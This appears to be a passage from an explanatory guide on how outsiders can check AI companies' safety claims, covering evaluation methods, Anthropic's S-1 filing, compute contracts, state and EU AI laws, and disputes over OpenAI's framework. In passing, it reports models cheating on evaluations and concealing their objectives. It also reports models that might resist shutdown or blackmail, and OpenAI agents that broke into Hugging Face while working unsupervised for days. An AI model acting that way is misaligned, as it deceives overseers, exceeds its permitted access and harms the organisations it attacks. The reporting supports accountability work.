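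OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign would be progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration caused by AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, for a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Anthropic has had no equivalent of High since version 3.0.

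In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The definitions of Critical capability and the clause about other developers are the parts of the April 2025 version most worth comparing with the new one.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In February, the company added an approach to models that might deceive their developers, and said its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. In September, it added a critical capability level, its term for a threshold, for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier, so a model that became dangerously good at changing people's minds could cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

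### When are two evaluation results comparable?

A company can change its tests while keeping the same framework. In version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, one warning sign was a 50% success rate on a published list of tasks related to a model copying itself and surviving without human help. An outsider who knew the score could compare it with that threshold. Since version 2.0, Anthropic has made a broader argument from whichever tests it considers best. This may well be better science, because old tests become less useful as models improve, but outsiders need to know much more about each test to assess the argument.

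To compare two results, they need a record of:

- the exact model version, since a company may test an earlier checkpoint than the one it releases
- the tasks, including any that the testers added, removed or corrected
- the effort allowed, such as the number of attempts, the computing time, the tools and any extra training
- whether safeguards were on or off
- the scoring rule, including how it treats refusals, errors and cheating

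The effort testers put into an evaluation can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 20% of attempts. If testers give it ten independent attempts and count any success as a pass, it will pass about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step. It thought the omission was unlikely to have hidden much ability, but a later test that used these techniques could show an improvement even if the model were the same.

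Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses 30 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 50 of the other 70, it scores 50%. With refusals switched off, it might score 71%, assuming the refused tasks were no harder than the rest. For this reason, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests of dangerous capabilities on models without safety training. Someone testing the public product would usually get the lower score.

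The scoring rule can greatly change an evaluation's result. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%, so this model's horizon reaches tasks of this length under the second and third rules but not the first.

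How to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a week's work should count it as failure. Discarding those attempts might suit a reader worried about what the model could do if it tried honestly, though this could overstate its ability if models cheat most on tasks they can't do. It is a serious mistake to compare two models' figures when they were scored under different rules.

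A correction can also make old and new figures incomparable. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A model that METR had put at 10 hours in February might come out at 8 hours after the correction. If a new model then scored 9 hours, a reader comparing it with the February figure would think it was worse than the old model, when it was better. The remedy is to recalculate all the old results with the new method and keep both sets with their dates.

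### Which safeguards can outsiders test?

Outsiders can test the safeguards they encounter when using a public product. The main ones are refusals by the model itself and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. A tester can look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around these safeguards, or send the same prompts every month and record how many the product blocks.

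The set of test prompts has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If a product blocks 19 of 20 prompts one month and 17 the next, the difference could easily be chance. If it blocks 190 of 200 and then 170, chance is a very unlikely explanation, as long as the prompts are reasonably independent. But the tester still wouldn't know whether the company had changed the model, the classifier or how it treats the tester's account.

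A block rate is also a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker, who needs only one jailbreak that works reliably. Companies therefore pay outsiders to find jailbreaks through bug bounties. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that could find at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September.

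Outsiders supplied one side of that comparison, but Anthropic ran the other and judged the result. An independent expert could repeat part of the comparison by attacking the public classifiers. Breaking them quickly would cast doubt on Anthropic's claim. Failing to break them would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the expert might have missed a weakness. Neither result would show how well the safeguards work for trusted customers, for whom Anthropic relaxes some of the classifiers.

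The security of model weights is much harder to test, since nobody can legally try to steal them without the company's permission. A known theft would show that the security had failed, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it works, because the company might not notice a theft or might not disclose it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Anthropic's claims that it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. There is no public list of these issues, and the number alone doesn't show how well protected Anthropic's systems are now or were before.

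Internal monitoring is just as hidden. It includes the systems that watch what AI models do inside the company and block dangerous actions. Users of the public product never encounter these systems, and an outsider couldn't tell if the company switched them off.

To check hidden safeguards, outsiders again have to compare documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, with sections on weight security and the monitoring's limitations. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must follow the practices described in its risk reports or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A careful reader can ask why a safeguard has disappeared from the next appendix without explanation, but only someone with access to Anthropic's systems could find out that the company had weakened a safeguard and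 left its description unchanged.

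## What do stock-market filings reveal?

A company files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe its business, finances, management and risks, and the law largely dictates the contents. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November and listed its shares on 19 November. The filing contains accounts, contracts, voting rules and warnings about human extinction, and some of these reveal much more than others.

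### Who checks an S-1?

Anthropic first sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 in June, and announced then that it would have the option of going public once the SEC completed its review. SEC staff look for missing or unclear information and send the company written questions. They don't audit its books, inspect its data centres or judge whether its shares are a good investment, so an S-1 that contains errors can still pass the review.

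Most of the fact-checking is done by people whom investors can sue along with the company. An accounting firm audits the annual accounts. The banks that sell the shares investigate the company's claims, because a reasonable investigation is their main legal defence. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A bank's lawyers can ask to see a contract or an invoice, but they have no standard procedure for finding out whether a model conceals its goals.

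The review also produces public records. A company that submits a draft confidentially must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, as Next Wave Wire's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI to SEC, Flipping the AI IPO Timeline* (2026) explains, so outsiders can compare Anthropic's June draft with its October filing. Between the two, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, and Amodei called for slower progress. New or reworded warnings in the later filing might show how the company's lawyers reacted. The SEC also normally publishes its questions and the company's answers, but not until at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest.

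### How liability differs between statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy a company's shares sue if the registration statement for those shares contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

The damages cover only a fall below the price at which the company sold the shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If a falsehood came to light and the price fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in all, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. At the 30 November closing price of $106.45, they would generally have had nothing to claim under Section 11, even if the filing was false. Other laws would still apply, but under the main one investors must prove intent or recklessness.

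The annual accounts are the best-supported part of an S-1, because an auditor tests them against outside records and is also liable for them. Accounts for part of a year usually get only a lighter review, and most of Anthropic's 2026 figures come from such accounts. Readers can at least check that the figures agree with each other. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, and The Tech Portal gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter. The sum, $33.25 billion, matches the company's nine-month total to within rounding.

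Descriptions of the business aren't audited, but a false statement of fact in them, such as a wrong headcount, carries the same liability as one in the audited financial statements. Opinions are harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion doesn't count as a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Investors would have a much better case against a company that wrote that it believed its safeguards were effective if the company's own tests had shown otherwise.

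Companies must describe their main risks, and these warnings also protect them, because an investor who read one before buying has a weaker complaint. However, a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this. It had warned that someone might misuse its users' data when, according to the SEC, it knew that a developer already had.

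Forecasts get less legal protection in an S-1 than in a company's later filings. A 1995 law shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes first public share offerings. Courts sometimes give similar protection to forecasts in an S-1, but companies still have good reason to keep them vague. According to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026), Anthropic expects AI that could exceed the cognitive abilities of top human experts to "become widely available within a few years". This forecast has no exact date or test, so it would be very hard to prove wrong, and Anthropic risked little by making it.

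### What the risk warnings show

According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing (about 28%) and 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) in the filing by SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI. Other outlets put Anthropic's filing at 300 to 400 pages, perhaps because they counted the accounts and attachments differently.

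We can learn little about what Anthropic believes from the number of pages, since long lists of risks are common, as Jay Ritter noted. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. He called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

thezvi, the blog of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, takes almost the opposite view, that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He points out that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic writes that people have raised such concerns, including some "within our organization", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports. That is a statement about who is worried, and it doesn't give the company's own estimate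 of the danger. Nolan notes that Amodei has elsewhere put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Ritter and Mowshowitz could both be right. Fear of lawsuits explains why Anthropic included the warning, and its wish to sell shares could explain why the warning is so bland. For both reasons, the wording is poor evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are.

The risk section also contains statements about the present. Anthropic writes that its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. These statements deserve more weight than those about what "could" happen, because Anthropic's staff could contradict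 them if they were false and because they make the product look worse.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that models might "resist shutdown" and behave in ways resembling blackmail, but press reports leave it unclear whether this describes current or future models. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, in the British edition of International Business Times, reports that the warning concerns advanced future systems and that Anthropic doesn't allege that Claude behaves this way now. The Australian edition reports that some models have already shown self-preserving behaviour. Both could be right, because a model may do things in a contrived test that nobody has seen it do in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test.

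After the Facebook case, Anthropic had a legal reason to mention real events alongside hypothetical ones. It seems to have done so for hacking. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the filing cites the recent security incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously.

The filing is most revealing about recursive self-improvement. In the risk section, Anthropic warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. But Mowshowitz says recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. The plan is better evidence than the warning, because Anthropic had less legal need to include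 it and because it is in tension with the company's calls for slower progress. Including the plan also gives investors a reason to complain if Anthropic later restricts this work.

### What the computing contracts show about the cost of slowing down

A contract is stronger evidence than a warning because Anthropic has to pay under it. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". It may also spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda.

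Reports of the total differ widely. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian article, gives one of the lower figures, citing Reuters.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi |
| At least $518 billion | Computing infrastructure over ten years | 24 Chasa |
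| About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers, added together | Kahawatungu |
| About $800 billion | Computing commitments | thezvi |
| About $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, as of the amended filing | The Tech Portal |

The figures probably differ largely because they count different things. Some contracts have a minimum and others a maximum, and the largest total includes more than computing. The part that Anthropic can't avoid paying is the useful figure for judging the cost of a slowdown. According to 24 Chasa, about 80% of the $518 billion is under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. That is roughly $414 billion.

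These contracts help estimate the most a delay could directly cost. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within twelve months, or about $8 billion every six weeks. If a six-week delay left all the contracted capacity idle, Anthropic would waste $8 billion. If the delayed run needed only a tenth of that capacity, the waste would be about $0.8 billion, and even less if Anthropic used the chips to serve customers instead. The larger cost would come later, if Anthropic's next model fell behind and customers left.

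Anthropic could afford a short delay despite its contracts. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The total, about $237 billion, would cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate. But it is only about a quarter of the total commitments, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing. A slowdown of several years would put far more pressure on it than one of six weeks.

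The contracts show that Anthropic has a strong financial reason to keep its products selling, and anyone weighing its statements about risk should take that into account. They don't prove that Anthropic thinks the danger is low. A company would want the same chips if it believed AI was very dangerous but expected rivals to build it anyway, or if it expected a long halt to training but growing demand for its existing models.

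Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's suppliers, also each own a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud services. A long slowdown would hurt them in several ways, although their class of shares generally carries no vote.

### Checking one contract in two companies' filings

When two listed companies sign a large contract with each other, outsiders can compare their descriptions of it. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, under several agreements signed or amended between May and October 2026. In the S-1, Anthropic puts the total at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expects in December.

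The amounts are consistent, since $120.5 billion would cover about 39 months at $3.1 billion a month, which fits lower fees during 2026 followed by about three years at the full rate. However, Anthropic may have to pay much less than the total. An analyst note by PitchBook (2026), written before the S-1 was public, described a clause that lets either side end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. If that clause covers all the current agreements, Anthropic could leave after paying about $9.3 billion, less than a tenth of the total. Slowing down would then cost much less than the full $120.5 billion, at least with this supplier.

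Readers can check this against SpaceX's filings. SpaceX listed in June, so its S-1 can't cover anything the two companies agreed between then and October. A lower figure in the S-1 therefore wouldn't show that either company was wrong. A fair comparison must use SpaceX's later reports and match four terms: the total, the monthly fee, the end date and the right to cancel.

Accounting rules require a seller to report the revenue it expects from work it has contracted to do but not yet done. If the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, the seller generally leaves out revenue from after the date the customer could cancel. If SpaceX reported only a few months of expected revenue from Anthropic, that would support PitchBook's description, whereas three years' worth would suggest that the two companies had since dropped the clause.

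### Who could decide to slow down?

The S-1 also describes who could order a slowdown. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on its safety policy, elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders can't outvote either the co-founders or the Trust.

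This arrangement ends if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the company cancels the Class F share without payment. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he considers it a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Until then, he says, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

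Voting rules are strong evidence of who controls a company because they are legally binding, but they don't show how those people will use that control. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' control makes that promise easier to keep, since shareholders who disliked a delay could sell their shares but couldn't vote the founders out. The founders would still need to keep customers, lenders and staff, but their control would make it hard for them to blame shareholders if Anthropic didn't slow down.

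Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as ruling out pacing the frontier alone. Five weeks after filing it, Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay, which no rival had agreed to match. The delay is consistent with that reading if pacing means a lasting reduction in the rate of progress, because it covers a single run and Anthropic had already mentioned it in the filing. But it contradicts a broader reading of the S-1, that Anthropic would never make a sacrifice unless its rivals did too. This supports Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

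Legal limits on publicity may explain why investors learned so little about the delay in October. The Paypers notes that these limits apply while a company's registration statement is pending. It would have been risky for Amodei to publish his long essay about Anthropic's virtues before the listing, and he published it 11 days afterward.

In that essay, Amodei also claimed that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't check this from the company's accounts, which record the money it earned but not the money it turned down. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, although Amodei says it was holding back its Mythos model for most of that time. Revenue might have risen faster if Anthropic had sold Mythos widely, but outsiders would need its internal sales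 forecasts to estimate how much faster. Accounting rules also don't require a company to report safety research separately from other research, so its accounts may not show how much it spends on safety.

### What must Anthropic report now that it is listed?

A listed US company files an annual report with audited accounts (a 10-K) and a shorter report after each of the first three quarters (a 10-Q). Its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify both. Anthropic's first annual report, covering 2026, should be due by the end of March 2027. Outsiders can then compare its risk warnings and computing commitments with those in the S-1, as they can compare versions of a safety framework.

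Some events require a report, called an 8-K, within four business days. They include the departure of a director, major agreements outside the ordinary course of business, and any cybersecurity incident that the company decides is material, but not a pause in a training run. A theft of model weights would very probably be material to Anthropic, so the absence of a report of one is now slightly better evidence that the company knows of no theft. The evidence is still limited, partly because the US attorney general can let a company delay its report for reasons of national security.

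Executives' statements outside these reports can also lead to lawsuits. SEC Rule 10b-5 prohibits knowingly or recklessly misleading investors anywhere, including on a personal website. In 2018, the SEC charged Elon Musk over a tweet claiming he had secured the funding to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Such lawsuits can also fail, and investors who sued Musk over the same affair lost before a jury in 2023. If Anthropic had invented its pretraining delay, Amodei's essay could expose both him and the company to such claims. Anthropic's word is still the only evidence for the delay, but lying about it would carry more legal risk now than before the listing.

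The SEC has already acted against several companies and executives for exaggerating their use of AI:

- In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.
- In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had claimed that its drive-through software removed the need for staff to take orders, when most orders needed human help.
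- In April 2025, the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases which contract workers were making by hand.

In each case, investigators could check the claim against a simple record, such as how many orders needed human help. No such record exists for a claim that a model is well aligned. All the cases also involved companies that made their products sound better than they were. Investigators would be less likely to target a company for exaggerating the danger of its models, because investors seldom lose money by believing a warning. The law therefore discourages companies from overstating safety much more than from overstating danger.

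Outsiders can't yet examine OpenAI in the same way. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, reported on 26 October that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June and was likely to list by early 2027. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Outsiders can't compare that reason with OpenAI's finances until it publishes its filing. The most useful parts to compare with Anthropic's filing will then be the computing OpenAI must pay for whether or not it uses it, and how it describes the Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses that followed.

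## What do AI safety laws make companies disclose?

Securities law makes a company disclose what investors need to know. Newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union make frontier AI companies disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, whether or not they sell shares. These laws also turn some of a company's safety promises into legal duties. But much of what companies must report goes only to officials, and companies largely decide how much to promise.

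### Four laws compared

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which uses much of the wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

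The EU's AI Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
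| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California | For most duties, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Makers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
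| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report with each new model | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | Framework; a report with each new model; redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials receive | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Incident reports; audit reports; disclosure statement | Full framework and model reports; incident reports; notice that a model meets the threshold |
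| Which officials | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Attorney general; no required audit | Attorney general and the new office; no required audit | Independent auditor, every year | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
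| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Reports give different start dates for the Illinois audits. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) gives January 2027, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives January 2028. The earlier date probably comes from an older version of the bill, since the Daily Herald reports that lawmakers moved a date from 2027 to 2028 by amendment.

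The California and New York laws require every developer of a frontier model to report serious incidents, but only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, can be fined for not reporting them. A start-up that spent billions of dollars training a model before it had anything to sell could therefore hide an incident without risking a fine under either law.

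### What the public documents show

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. Under SB 53, the framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. A company has 30 days after making a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so during that time a reader could accuse it of breaking a rule that it has already changed.

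The report on each new model is due by the day of release, so outsiders can establish a violation without inside information if it is missing or late. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company can include all this in its system card. The report shows what the company says it found, but not whether the tests were any good. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

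These reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. SB 53 defines deployment as giving a third party access to a model, and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company could therefore use a very capable model for its own research for a year without publishing a report on it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to announce that it has paused training or explain why.

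SB 53 does, however, forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could cover a blog post or a chief executive's essay. If a company falsely claimed to have stopped training to secure its model weights, California's attorney general would have a good argument that it had broken this rule. The ban applies to exaggerating danger as well as safety, whereas securities law mostly discourages exaggerating safety. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

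### What only officials see

Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from public records laws in California and New York, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. California's legislators said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Because the reports are secret, a company may tell an emergency agency about a weakness that it would never reveal to attackers. But outsiders can't infer anything from the absence of public reports, because the company may have had no incidents, reported several, or broken the law by failing to report those it had.

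In both states, four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

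This definition leaves out some events that most people would want a government to know about, such as a foreign state stealing the weights of the world's most capable model but hurting nobody with them. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

As far as the public knows, OpenAI's models injured no one and caused nowhere near $1 billion of damage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The intrusion would therefore count only under the fourth heading, and only if the models had deceived OpenAI. Getting past a technical barrier is not necessarily deception, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it.

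There are no official incident counts yet. California's emergency office must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from 1 January 2028. With so few companies covered, even a total could be informative, but the narrow definition of an incident will keep it low. The total could be zero even if there were dozens of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. California's report also doesn't have to cover internal-use assessments, so the public may never learn what those contain.

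In both states, companies send summaries of those assessments every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. In California, a company only has to tell the emergency office about the other schedule, while in New York the new office has to agree to it.

The EU's confidential filings may be the most useful for checking a pause. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The company often knows this before training ends, because it reserves computing power in advance. The notice could therefore give officials a dated record of a planned training run, but it doesn't have to include a start date, and the public wouldn't see it.

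Signatories of the code also send the AI Office a full report on each model, including why they consider its risks acceptable. Outsiders can't compare this report with what the company tells customers and investors, but officials can, so a company takes a risk if it gives the public a rosier account than it gives the AI Office.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Companies at first adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and a company that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined. The company, not the state, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards.

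Only California's attorney general can sue for the fine. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need to identify which document is the company's legal framework, then show what the disputed clause required and that the company didn't do it. Good faith is a defence for misleading statements, but the law's clause on failing to follow a framework contains no such exception.

SB 53's $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, is far larger. For Anthropic, it would be about $1 billion based on revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone. For an American company, the publicity from losing a case under SB 53 would probably hurt more than the fine.

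### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of this arrangement came five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

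The clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High capability in cybersecurity, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model itself, for example if it deceives its developers or sabotages their research. The clause therefore concerns OpenAI's in-house use of the model more than its sale to customers.

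OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard software, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. This settles much of the factual question, so the main disagreement is about whether the clause applied.

OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks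 autonomously.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column explaining the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. According to another table, a model with High capability in any tracked category requires a report on misalignment safeguards. That would cover GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High in two categories, including biology. However, this requirement appears in a row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to autonomous models or isn't a firm promise.

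The literal wording favours the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it unambiguous, but Encode was one of three groups behind SB 53, according to a legislative analysis of the bill (California Legislature's *SB 53*), so it has an interest in seeing the law enforced. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the new version of the framework, is better evidence because it is not about GPT-5.3-Codex. It says that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, which supports the Midas Project's reading but also suggests that the clause was unclear.

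The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. The system card reports that a US government testing centre saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work on hard cyber tasks. But government experts had set the tasks, and OpenAI's definition requires a model to act without human direction.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the clause before the release. Instead, it published its interpretation in the system card the day it released the model, and promised to clarify the framework later. If companies can wait to explain what a rule means until it becomes inconvenient, the legal duty to follow it constrains them much less.

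The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute was still open in July, when *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy, at least for those models. OpenAI later announced that it monitored every use of its Astra model as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and that the monitors could trigger a response to interrupt dangerous actions. If this is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring is now much closer to what its critics said the framework required in February.

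### Investigations and lawsuits

At the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who was already investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out that a subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards.

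Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the intrusion the predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI had earlier called the intrusion a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. The allegations are unproven, but the case could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, some of which might become public at trial.

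The claims the Los Angeles Times describes, public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, rest on laws that apply to any company. SB 53 provides only for a fine, but a court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to stop or to repair the danger. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for such an order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight.

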